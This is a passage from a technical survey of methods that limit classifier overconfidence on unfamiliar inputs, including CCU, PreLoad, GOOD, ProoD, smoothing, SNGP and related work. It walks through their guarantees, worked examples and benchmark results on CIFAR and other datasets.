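With these guarantees, test error on CIFAR-10 was only slightly higher than the ordinary network's, at 5.8% against 5.6%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, at 25.9% against 23.3%. CCU was no better than outlier exposure at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 pictures, with an AUC of 94.2% against 95.3%. Gaussian bumps are a crude model of photographs, and for realistic pictures most of the benefit seems to come from training the classifier on unfamiliar images.

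The certificates also guarantee little about such pictures. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) examined how much CCU's confidence could rise if an attacker changed every colour value by up to 0.01. CCU measures distance in a stretched space that gives more weight to directions in which training pictures vary little, so the ball enclosing all those small changes has to be enormous. Even around static, the proved upper limits on confidence were higher than the network's highest confidence on any familiar test picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this failure on static to the mismatch between the two ways of measuring a change, but add that CCU's guarantees also don't extend to inputs as close to the training data as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10.

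### An extra class that outgrows the others

CCU needs a model of what pictures look like, which is arguably a harder problem than classifying them. Rashid and colleagues avoid density models with a design called PreLoad, which adds a "none of these" class. As the previous section explained, an ordinary extra class adds one more straight line, which may or may not end up on top. PreLoad replaces that line with a curve. If gⱼ(x) are the features in the network's last hidden layer, the extra logit is

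z_extra(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ × gⱼ(x)² + b, with every wⱼ > 0

The other logits remain weighted sums of the features themselves. When the features grow, the squares eventually win.

Suppose there is one feature, g, and the logits are 2g for cats, 0 for dogs and 0.1g² for the extra class. At g = 10 they are 20, 0 and 10, so the confidence in "cat" is 0.99995. At g = 20 the cat and extra logits tie, and at g = 30 the extra logit is 30 higher, leaving "cat" with almost no probability. If training had set the extra weight to 0.001, they would not tie until g = 2,000. The design ensures that the extra logit eventually overtakes the others, but the point where this happens depends on the trained weights, and the network may be almost certain of a wrong answer anywhere before it.

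Rashid and colleagues prove two theorems, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one applies to any network, whatever its activation functions. It shows that the probability of each original class tends to a limit below 1 as an input grows, which establishes only version A. If the features level off, as they do after layer normalization, the squared term levels off too, and the limit could be 0.9999.

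The stronger theorem is for ReLU networks. For almost every input, scaling the input up eventually makes the extra class the most probable, and the proof shows that the probability of this class tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two features have the same slope along the ray of scaled inputs. This seems doubtful for a layer that ends in ReLUs, since all inactive units have slope zero. But the proof only needs one feature to keep growing, because the square of that feature then outgrows every weighted sum.

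Even the stronger theorem doesn't quite give version B. It gives no formula for the distance, and far away the probability goes to the extra class instead of spreading evenly. If a system ignored the extra class and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, it would again be an ordinary ReLU network that gives near-certain answers far away.

In experiments, PreLoad rejected every input in the far-away tests that outlier exposure had failed, on all five datasets, which is consistent with the theorem. The square made little difference on realistic unfamiliar pictures. With the threshold set in the same way, a PreLoad network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 6.0% of unfamiliar inputs, averaged over six test collections. A network with an ordinary extra class accepted 5.7%, and one without an extra class accepted 51.1%. Both networks with an extra class had trained on the same 300,000 random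 images. This training, which is not part of the theorem, accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

The same comparison included a detector that fits Gaussians to the features of a trained network. It too rejected every far-away input, but it accepted 38.0% of the realistic ones, so rejecting all distant inputs evidently doesn't guarantee good detection of ordinary photographs.

### Bounding every input in a small box

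To get certificates for realistic pictures, Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes bounds on a network's output when each colour value can vary within a range, such as 0.49 to 0.51. For every unit in the first layer, the method finds the largest possible weighted sum by using the top of the range where a weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. It does the reverse to find the smallest. Applying ReLU to both sums gives the range of the unit's output, and the next layer takes these ranges as its inputs.

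Interval bounds are always valid but may be loose. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from 0.4 to 0.6. One unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and another computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the output is the first unit minus the second, interval bounds put it between −0.5 and 0.5, but the true range is −0.3 to 0.3. The upper bound of 0.5 would need x₁ to be 0.6 for one unit and 0.4 for the other, because the method does not account for both units sharing the same x₁. This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so the bounds are usually useless for a deep network with ordinary training.

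Bitterwolf and colleagues dealt with this by making the bounds part of the training loss. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), bounds the difference between every pair of logits over the box, uses those bounds to compute a ceiling on confidence, and trains the network to lower that ceiling around unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown a photograph of a chimpanzee, they proved that changing each colour value by up to 0.01 cannot raise confidence in any class above 22.7%. A classifier reaches roughly that confidence when its top logit leads each of the nine others by 0.97. A network trained with outlier exposure also had low confidence on the original photograph, but a search inside the same box found a nearly identical picture on which it was overconfident.

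The strength of these certificates varied a lot between tasks. One measure of it is the guaranteed AUC, which is the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher confidence than the proved ceiling for a random unfamiliar one. For a house-number classifier and changes of up to 0.03, the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-10 pictures was 98.1%. The classifier's accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above that of an ordinary network of the same kind.

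CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the unfamiliar training images included some that showed CIFAR-10's own classes. Forcing a low ceiling on confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on familiar images, and the ordinary AUC against CIFAR-100 fell to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for a plain network. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the bounds to only the easiest 80% of the unfamiliar images in each batch, the ordinary AUC recovered to 85.6%, but the guaranteed AUC dropped from 54.2% to 42.3%.

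In one of GOOD's best results, a digit classifier that had never trained on letters averaged 27.1% confidence on handwritten letters and 98.4% on digits. An ordinary network averaged 91.5% on the letters. Letters are near OOD for a digit classifier, and such cases matter most in practice. But the guaranteed AUC was only 3.3% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so the bounds couldn't show that the low confidence the network had learned would persist under changes that large.

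GOOD provides version C, but mostly through training. Interval bounds can be computed for any ReLU network, but the architecture does nothing to make them low. The method also restricts the choice of architecture, because the bounds stay tight only in fairly shallow networks. When its developers later tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the same settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### Moving the proof into a separate network

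Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, got around the restriction by splitting the job in two. Their design, ProoD, has a classifier of any size and a small second network, the discriminator, which outputs a probability s(x) that the input is familiar. The final answer mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal ones:

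p(y|x) = s(x) × p_net(y|x) + (1 − s(x)) / K

This has the same form as CCU, with the discriminator in place of the two densities. Since p_net is at most 1,

confidence ≤ s(x) + (1 − s(x)) / K = 1/K + s(x) × (K − 1)/K

With ten classes and s = 0.2, confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28, even if the classifier assigns probability 1 to one class. If interval bounds show that s stays below 0.2 for every input in a box, this proves that confidence never exceeds 0.28 in that box. The proof doesn't need to analyze the classifier, so the classifier can be arbitrarily deep.

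The discriminator has only five layers. Meinke and colleagues train it on its actual output for familiar pictures and on the upper end of its interval for unfamiliar ones. They then freeze it and train the classifier through the mixture formula, using outlier exposure. For CIFAR-10, the discriminator takes about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with about four for the classifier, but it adds less than a third to the classifier's memory. It can also be added to an existing classifier without retraining it, with somewhat weaker guarantees.

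#### The limit at infinity

A discriminator built from ReLUs could itself become overconfident far from the data and declare distant inputs familiar. Meinke and colleagues prevent this with a constraint on its last layer, which computes

g(x) = b − Σⱼ |wⱼ| × hⱼ(x), with s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

The features hⱼ are outputs of a ReLU, so they are never negative. Each weight on them is written as −e^(v), where v is a learned number, so the weights are always negative.

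Along any ray, each feature eventually becomes linear, with a slope that can't be negative because features can't fall below zero. If at least one feature keeps growing, g falls without limit, s tends to 0, and every class's probability tends to 1/K, whereas in an ordinary network the same linear growth causes overconfidence.

The theorem requires that some feature keeps growing. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which the discriminator's output stayed high, but it fell to zero in all 100 directions the search produced. A weaker guarantee holds even when the condition fails. Because g can never exceed b, s can never exceed 1 / (1 + e^(−b)) for any input. With b = 6 and ten classes, for example, confidence could never exceed 0.998. This is a weak limit, but it meets version A for every setting of the weights.

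ProoD doesn't fully meet version B, because the theorem gives no distance at which confidence becomes nearly uniform. It meets version C in the same way as GOOD. One can compute a ceiling on confidence around any input, but only training makes that ceiling low.

#### What the certificates are worth

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for a plain network. The "almost for free" in the title refers to this small difference. The table shows how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, as AUC in percent. In the last two columns, an attacker can change each colour value of the unfamiliar pictures by up to 0.01.

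| Unfamiliar pictures | Plain network | Outlier exposure | ProoD | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 0.9 | 46.1 |
| House numbers | 93.8 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| Classrooms | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.7 | 58.3 |
| Smooth noise | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.5 | 38.2 |

A guaranteed AUC of 53.3% is better than its closeness to chance suggests, because the attacker can alter every unfamiliar picture to make it look familiar to the detector, while the familiar pictures stay unchanged. Under such attacks, a detector that works well on ordinary pictures can score close to zero, as outlier exposure does. ProoD's guaranteed AUCs are far higher. They are also close to the best that any proof could achieve for these networks, even with a more precise method than interval bounds, because actual attacks brought the AUC to within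 1.4 points of the guarantee.

The first three columns matter more for errors that no attacker has caused. On CIFAR-100, ProoD was no better than the plain network. Where it was better, outlier exposure alone did about as well. Meinke and colleagues explain that the trained classifier already spreads its probabilities on most unfamiliar pictures, and that the discriminator is there for the ones an attacker has altered. The architecture adds protection against small changes and a safe limit on confidence at infinity, but it doesn't make the network any better at recognising that an unaltered photograph shows something new.

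The certificates are also in tension with ordinary performance. Without adjustment, the discriminator gives many inputs a low s because its training treats familiar and worst-case unfamiliar pictures as equally common. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant to its logit. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which raises an s of 0.2 to 0.83 and the ceiling on that input's confidence from 0.28 to 0.85. Where possible, they chose a constant that kept ordinary detection on their unfamiliar training images at least as good as outlier exposure's, and they accepted the weaker guarantees that resulted.

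When the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 9.1% of unaltered house numbers. Under attack it accepted all of them, and the proved upper limit on the acceptance rate was also 100%. Meinke and colleagues state that no current method, including their own, can give useful bounds on this worst-case false positive rate. The guaranteed AUC is above zero because many familiar pictures have confidence above the ceilings, but a threshold low enough to accept 95% of familiar pictures is below nearly all of the ceilings.

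The paper names two other limits. The method needs a suitable training set of unfamiliar images, and the results depend on which set is used. The certified changes are also tiny, since 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file. The guarantees did carry over to changes about three times as large, with the figure for CIFAR-100 falling from 46.1% to 39.2%. But two photographs of the same chimpanzee taken a second apart would normally differ by much more than that, so a certificate for one doesn't apply to the other. A new certificate can be computed for the second photograph, but the limit it places on the model's confidence may be 0.99.

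The mixture formula also assumes that unfamiliar inputs carry no information about the label. This is reasonable for an image of a chimpanzee given to a classifier with no chimpanzee class, but it may not be for a dragonfly on a strange background. If the classifier gives "dragonfly" a probability of 0.99 and the discriminator outputs 0.2, the final confidence is 0.28, so the correct answer is too uncertain to use.

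### Smoothing, and the move back to measurement

Low ceilings in GOOD and ProoD require special training. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use a different source of certificates that works for any classifier. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's output with its average over many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Nearby inputs have nearly the same noisy copies, so the average can't change abruptly. Whatever the original network's weights, a change of total length L can raise the smoothed confidence by at most

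√(2/π) × L/σ ≈ 0.8 × L/σ

Length here means straight-line distance. If an input's smoothed confidence is 0.15, no change to the input of length σ/4 can raise that confidence above 0.35.

In one respect this is the purest example of version C, because the limit on how fast confidence can rise comes entirely from the averaging step. But the protected region is small. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.01 is a change of length 0.55. With σ = 0.25, the formula then allows confidence to rise by 1.77, which is no limit because confidence cannot exceed 1. More noise gives a tighter limit but makes the picture harder to classify. Franco and colleagues therefore put a denoiser, an image-generating model that removes most of the noise, in front of the classifier. They also add a ProoD-style discriminator to cover small changes to every pixel and the limit at infinity. They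 report that the average of all their detection measures improved on earlier approaches by about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

The smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. In practice, it also holds only with high probability, because a system can't compute the average exactly and has to estimate it from many noisy copies of the input.

More recent work on attacks against detectors has mainly improved measured resistance. *HALO* (2025) adapts a training method that balances accuracy on clean and attacked pictures, and reports better results than existing methods across several datasets and types of attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) again uses noisy copies but needs no retraining. Its detector, ROSS, computes a familiarity score for each copy, takes the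 median, and measures how much the scores vary. Scores for unfamiliar pictures tend to vary more, so ROSS gives a bonus for stability, but only to inputs whose median score is high enough to be plausible. Without that condition, it would reward some very strange inputs whose scores are low but steady.

ROSS beats earlier methods by up to 40 AUROC points under attack, and it resists both attacks that make unfamiliar pictures look familiar and attacks that do the reverse. Stoica and colleagues describe this as empirical resistance, which is weaker than a certificate. Meinke and colleagues had shown how large the difference between the two can be when they retested ATOM, a detector trained on unfamiliar images chosen to be difficult. ATOM's developers had reported nearly perfect AUCs under attack. Under stronger attacks that changed the pictures less, the AUC of the published CIFAR-10 network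 fell to 14.4% against CIFAR-100 and 8.6% against house numbers.

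## Measuring distance from the training data

A guarantee about inputs far from the training data depends on how one measures distance. The radial basis function network uses pixel distance, the straight-line distance between two pictures' pixel values. By this measure, a harmless change can be larger than one that alters the meaning. A standard picture of a handwritten digit has 784 grey values, each between 0 and 1. Changing every value by 0.1 moves the picture 2.8 away and leaves the digit the same. Drawing a bar six pixels long and one pixel thick at the top of a 1 moves the picture at most 2.45 and can turn the digit into a 7.

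In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data, under a metric that suits the data. For sentences, a suitable metric would reflect similarity of meaning. The definition assumes such a metric but doesn't supply one.

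Their formula for the distance is also odd, because it averages the squared distance to all the training inputs. Suppose half the training data lie at −5 and half at 5. The average squared distance is 25 at 0, where there are no data, and 50 at 5, where half the data lie. The distance to the nearest training input is 5 at 0 and 0 at 5, which is presumably the desired result, and later work uses this distance instead.

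### The case for uniform predictions

Liu and colleagues argue for distance awareness by treating prediction as a game between the model and nature. The model has learned how labels depend on inputs inside the training domain, but nature may choose any labels outside it. The aim is to find the prediction with the best worst-case score under a proper scoring rule.

With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a cross-entropy of 2.30 whatever the label is. A prediction of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class has a cross-entropy of 0.09 if the label is "cat" and 4.61 if it is anything else. Any non-uniform prediction gives some class a probability below 0.1, and in the worst case that class is the correct one, so the uniform prediction is the only one that minimizes the worst-case cross-entropy. The proof covers a broad family of scoring rules that includes cross-entropy and the Brier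 score, which is the squared error of the probabilities.

Over all inputs, the best prediction is then

p(y|x) = P(familiar) × p_model(y|x) + P(unfamiliar) × 1/K

which is also the mixture that CCU computes from its two densities.

The formula's main assumption is that P(familiar) is known. Given a correctly low P(familiar) for the photosphere, a classifier could easily avoid labeling it "jellyfish" with 99% confidence. Liu and colleagues call distance awareness a necessary condition for good uncertainty, arguing that judging whether an input is familiar requires a good notion of distance. That is plausible, but the proof requires only P(familiar), which a model could get some other way, for instance from a detector trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

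*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, adds that the argument for a uniform prediction also assumes that labels are chosen adversarially and that classes have clearly distinct meanings. A uniform prediction for a pickup truck would lose a CIFAR-10 classifier's sensible lean towards "truck", much as ProoD's mixture can lose a correct "dragonfly". It would also lose correct answers for distant inputs when the training data determine those answers.

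### A Gaussian process as the last layer

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) changes an ordinary network in two ways. First, it replaces the output layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features, h(x), and an ordinary output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of them. Confidence then depends on how far the features lie from the boundary between classes, and that distance need not reflect how far the input is from the training data.

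A Gaussian process is a model that treats a function's values at different inputs as jointly normally distributed, with values at nearby inputs strongly correlated. In SNGP the correlation between two inputs is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x')‖² / 2)

which is 0.61 at a feature distance of 1, 0.14 at 2 and 0.01 at 3. Before training, each logit has a mean of zero and a fixed variance. A training example moves the mean and lowers the variance nearby, and has almost no effect far away.

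To get a confidence, the model divides the mean logit by √(1 + 0.39 × variance) before applying softmax. Suppose there are two classes, a starting variance of 1 and a single training example, which sets the gap between the logits to exactly 4:

| Feature distance | Mean logit gap | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
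| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Unlike the temperature in ordinary temperature scaling, the divisor rises with distance from the training data. It has little effect in this example, because dividing a gap of 4 by its largest value, 1.18, still gives a confidence of 0.97. Nearly all of the drop in confidence comes from the mean returning to zero. A larger starting variance would give the divisor more influence, and SNGP tunes that variance on held-out familiar data.

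An exact Gaussian process of this kind would satisfy version B in feature space. But its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so SNGP approximates it. SNGP passes the features through 1,024 cosine waves with fixed random frequencies and offsets, and learns only their weights. The approximation weakens the guarantee in two ways.

First, a finite sum of cosines is bounded for any given weights, so version A holds, but far from the data it keeps fluctuating around zero instead of decaying. Liu and colleagues noticed these fluctuations in a one-dimensional test.

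Second, a large enough dataset can determine 1,024 weights almost exactly, which shrinks the variance everywhere, including where there are no data. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier experiment in which the training inputs had a gap in the middle. With a million training examples, SNGP's uncertainty inside the gap fell to almost nothing, while every other method they tested still showed uncertainty there.

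### Feature collapse

A distance-aware output layer can only measure distance between features. If two inputs have identical features, no output layer can tell them apart.

Suppose each input has two coordinates, the second is near zero in all the training data, and the label depends only on the first. A network can reach perfect accuracy with the feature h(x) = x₁. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) then have the same feature. If (1, 0) is in the training data, the Gaussian process treats (1, 1000) exactly as it treats that training example. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) describes this feature collapse as a basic problem for classifiers, which need only the features that separate their classes.

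SNGP's second change is meant to prevent it. The aim is a two-sided Lipschitz condition, which ties distances between features to distances between inputs:

L₁ × d(x, x') ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x'), with L₁ > 0

The upper limit stops tiny changes to the input from having large effects, while the lower limit stops clearly different inputs from sharing features. With an exact Gaussian process, the lower limit would also extend version B from features to inputs. If predictions are nearly uniform beyond a feature distance of r, they would be nearly uniform beyond an input distance of r/L₁.

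Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, can provide both limits. Each block adds a correction to its input, computing x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α, where α is below 1, the block multiplies them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Over n blocks, the limits are (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. For 12 blocks and α = 0.1, features can be between 0.28 and 3.1 times as far apart as the inputs. For α = 0.5, the range is 1/4,096 to 130, which still rules out collapse but barely constrains distances.

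To keep α small, SNGP uses spectral normalization. After each training step, it estimates the most a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a chosen maximum c. Liu and colleagues choose c by performance on held-out data, which doesn't guarantee that c is below 1. If c is 1 or more, the lower limit vanishes.

A bigger obstacle is that the result for residual blocks assumes as many features as input values, whereas classifiers usually compress, say from 3,072 colour values to 512 features. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology implies that any continuous function from 3,072 numbers to 512 gives identical features to some pair of inputs at any chosen distance apart. So such a network cannot have an L₁ above zero. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation of distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable". It is undesirable because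 a classifier has to ignore some differences, and because a very small α means each block barely changes its input. They settle for approximate preservation, so SNGP's architecture discourages feature collapse but does not rule it out.

Spectral normalization helps preserve straight-line distance between inputs. By that measure, adding the bar that turns a 1 into a 7 changes an image less than slightly adjusting its brightness does. Text has the same problem, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Liu and colleagues discuss this mismatch between distance and meaning but leave it for later work.

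### What each half of SNGP contributes

Liu and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for detecting unfamiliar inputs, averaged over ten training runs. The chatbot data contain requests for 150 services, plus requests that fit none of them. The DNA data contain training sequences from ten kinds of bacteria and test sequences from 60 kinds discovered later.

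| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Ordinary network | Spectral normalization only | Gaussian process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.6 | 94.5 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot requests | Other requests | 89.7 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Bacterial DNA | New bacteria | 64.0 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

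On CIFAR-10 pictures, adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process doesn't improve results. This fits poorly with the theory, because spectral normalization is supposed to make feature distance meaningful. It clearly helps with the chatbot requests, and it also helped on two-dimensional toy data, where a network with only the Gaussian process stayed confident far from the training points and the full SNGP did not. For near OOD pictures, such as CIFAR-10 shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier, neither spectral normalization nor the Gaussian process helps much.

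The gain in calibration is larger. On CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, expected calibration error was 0.258 for the ordinary network and 0.060 for SNGP. The Gaussian process alone reached 0.059, so it again accounts for all of the gain.

Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its pictures, further raised the Gaussian process network's AUROC against house numbers, from 96.4% to 97.8%. People choose the alterations, so training on them teaches the network which changes leave a picture's meaning intact. Liu and colleagues expect this to produce a better metric than spectral normalization does, but only near the training data. Any such improvement also comes from training, so the architecture does not guarantee it.

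Ataei and colleagues tested distance awareness directly by counting how often a model's uncertainty rose or stayed the same after a small step away from the nearest training point. On photographs of faces, each reduced to 100 numbers, this held at every test input for an exact Gaussian process but at only 55% of them for SNGP. SNGP was at a disadvantage because it fitted the task badly and because it stores no training points, so the test measured distance to a set of representative points instead.

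### Simpler ways to use feature distance

Two related designs avoid the Gaussian process. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns one central point per class in feature space and bases its confidence on the distance to the closest one. To prevent feature collapse, it adds a training penalty when the output changes too quickly or too slowly as the input changes. The penalty takes a lot of computation, and the central points are hard to learn when there are many classes. Postels and colleagues could not get DUQ to train stably on CIFAR-100.

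Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) uses spectral normalization and keeps the ordinary softmax layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under all of them. Ataei and colleagues point out that this assumes the features of a class follow a Gaussian. DDU leaves the softmax confidence unchanged, so it prevents confident errors only in a system that checks the density before relying on that confidence.

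### Familiarity and correctness

Most early tests of these methods measured only whether they could detect unfamiliar inputs. Postels and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimates also show which predictions are wrong once the inputs have shifted. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and corrupted the test images in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of simulated street scenes under midday sun, then lowered the sun and added rain in the test scenes.

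The table shows how well each method's uncertainty separates correct from incorrect predictions, measured by AUROC in percent. Postels and colleagues call this calibration, although AUROC measures only ranking. The softmax row uses entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | Damaged CIFAR-100 | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 78.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
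| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | failed to train | failed to train |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 46.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 86.3 |

DDU does worse than plain softmax throughout, and in the driving test it does worse than guessing. Postels and colleagues describe SNGP as the only distance-based method that consistently beats softmax, although the two perform equally well in the driving test. SNGP is also the only one of the three whose uncertainty comes from its predicted probabilities.

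One explanation is that a score based only on feature density flags an unfamiliar picture as suspicious even when the network labels it correctly, as with the dragonfly on a strange background. Li and colleagues object to detection by feature distance on broader grounds.

If these methods work because they preserve distance, enforcing that constraint more strongly should help. Postels and colleagues tested this by training small networks on handwritten digits, then rotating the digits in steps from 0 to 180 degrees. They report a correlation between the strength of the constraint and the quality of the uncertainty estimates of 0.58 for SNGP, −0.30 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ, meaning that a stronger constraint went with worse estimates for DUQ. They suspect that straight-line distance isn't meaningful for images. A method that uses no measure of distance between inputs, and instead trains the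 network to keep enough information to reconstruct the image, had a correlation of 0.76, which supports this explanation.

The rotation test is slightly unfair because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. The network's answer counts as wrong, even though the picture is close to the training data by any reasonable distance measure.

### Distance and a certified error rate

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether feature distance lets a classifier answer more inputs at a guaranteed error rate. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and compared five scores for deciding when to abstain: confidence, entropy, distance from the centre of the predicted class in feature space, confidence and entropy combined, and all three combined.

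The guarantee comes from a separate set of labelled pictures. For each score and threshold, the method counts how many of these pictures the classifier would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then computes an upper limit on the true error rate. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, and set the limits so that all of them hold at once with 95% probability. This makes each limit strict, so certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 171 answered pictures, even if every answer is correct.

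The next table gives the share of the 10,000 test pictures that the classifier answered with a certified error rate of at most 5%.

| Score | 250 labelled pictures | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none certified | none certified | 62.0% |
| All three combined | none certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 250 labelled pictures, neither score that used distance could certify the target. At 70% coverage, distance let through 157 errors among 7,000 test pictures, and entropy let through 43. At those rates, the chance of 171 answers in a row without an error is about 2% for distance and 35% for entropy. Adding distance to the other two signals made them worse. Gogulapati suggests that much of the information in distance duplicates confidence and that the rest is mostly noise, but he didn't test this.

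In this experiment, distance from the class centre was a poor way to find the network's mistakes on familiar pictures. The evidence comes from only one training run, one dataset and one architecture, and the distance measure was deliberately simple, ignoring correlations between features. Despite its name, ShiftGuard includes no shifted data, so the results don't show whether distance can detect unfamiliar inputs.

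### Bounding the error instead

Ataei and colleagues instead use distance to bound how wrong a prediction could be. They assume the true function is Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Suppose the temperature along a road changes by at most 2 degrees per kilometre, and a sensor at kilometre 3 reads 10 degrees. At kilometre 3.5 the temperature must be between 9 and 11 degrees. If a second sensor at kilometre 4 reads 11 degrees, the temperature at 3.5 must also be between 10 and 12, so it must be between 10 and 11. At kilometre 10, six kilometres beyond the last sensor, the range is −1 to 23.

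For a model that obeys the same limit L and fits the training data up to some noise,

|true value − prediction| ≤ 2L × (distance to the nearest training input) + (largest noise)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the truth and the prediction can move away from each other. At kilometre 3.5, with no noise, it allows an error of up to 2 degrees, a looser bound than the range from the two sensors. Ataei and colleagues tighten the bound with a network called K-DAREK, whose last stage consists of splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at selected training points.

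In one test, several models were trained on a curve with its middle hidden. The hidden part contained a bump 10 units high. The test was repeated for five curves. Inside the hidden part, SNGP's range of three standard deviations missed the true value at 64% to 79% of the test points, depending on the curve. K-DAREK's bounds always contained the true value, but they were wide. For one curve, the average bound was 37, although the curve's values span at most 16.

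A bound of this kind comes closer to version D than anything else in this family, because it concerns the answer itself. But it depends on L, which nobody knows in practice, so K-DAREK estimates it from the training data. Ataei and colleagues tested what happens when the estimate is too low. For a noisy cosine curve, the true value fell outside the bounds at 1.5% of test points with the full estimate of L, 6.6% with half of it and 44.5% with a tenth. The accuracy of the predictions barely changed, so a user could not have detected the problem from the fit. The training data can't supply the missing information either, because a steep valley between two sensors doesn't show up in their readings.

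The method predicts numbers, and Ataei and colleagues say that it doesn't directly cover outputs that jump, such as class labels. One could apply the same reasoning to the true probability of a class, but with pixel distance the bound stops being useful very close to the training data. If adding a bar to a picture moves it by 2.45 and can lower the probability of "1" from 1 to 0, then L is at least 0.41. The bound then allows any probability for pictures more than 2.45 from the nearest training picture, and changing every grey value by 0.1 moves a digit farther than that.

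## What Bayesian and evidential networks guarantee

A Bayesian neural network gets its uncertainty from the many settings of its weights that fit the training data about equally well, so it doesn't need to measure distance between inputs. These settings usually agree on pictures like the training examples. If they disagree about an unfamiliar picture, averaging their answers lowers the confidence. Any guarantee therefore depends on whether the settings disagree about unfamiliar pictures.

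### Averaging over weights

Before training, a Bayesian model assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. This is the prior, and it usually treats each weight as a Gaussian variable centred on zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the probability that this setting gives to the training labels, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The outcome is the posterior. To make a prediction, the model averages over it:

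p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) × p(w | data) dw

Ordinary training instead keeps one setting, roughly the most probable one under the posterior.

Suppose a classifier has two classes and one feature, φ, its logit gap is wφ, and after training the values −1, 2 and 3 are equally probable for w. At φ = 1, they give the first class probabilities of 0.27, 0.88 and 0.95, which average 0.70. At φ = 100, they give almost exactly 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. Far from the data, each value of w produces a near-certain prediction, but the average stays uncertain because the three values give high probability to different classes. If the values were 1, 2 and 3, they would all give high probability to the first class, and the average would tend to 1 as φ grows.

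A real network has far too many weights to compute this average exactly. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance

Σ = (H + I/s²)⁻¹

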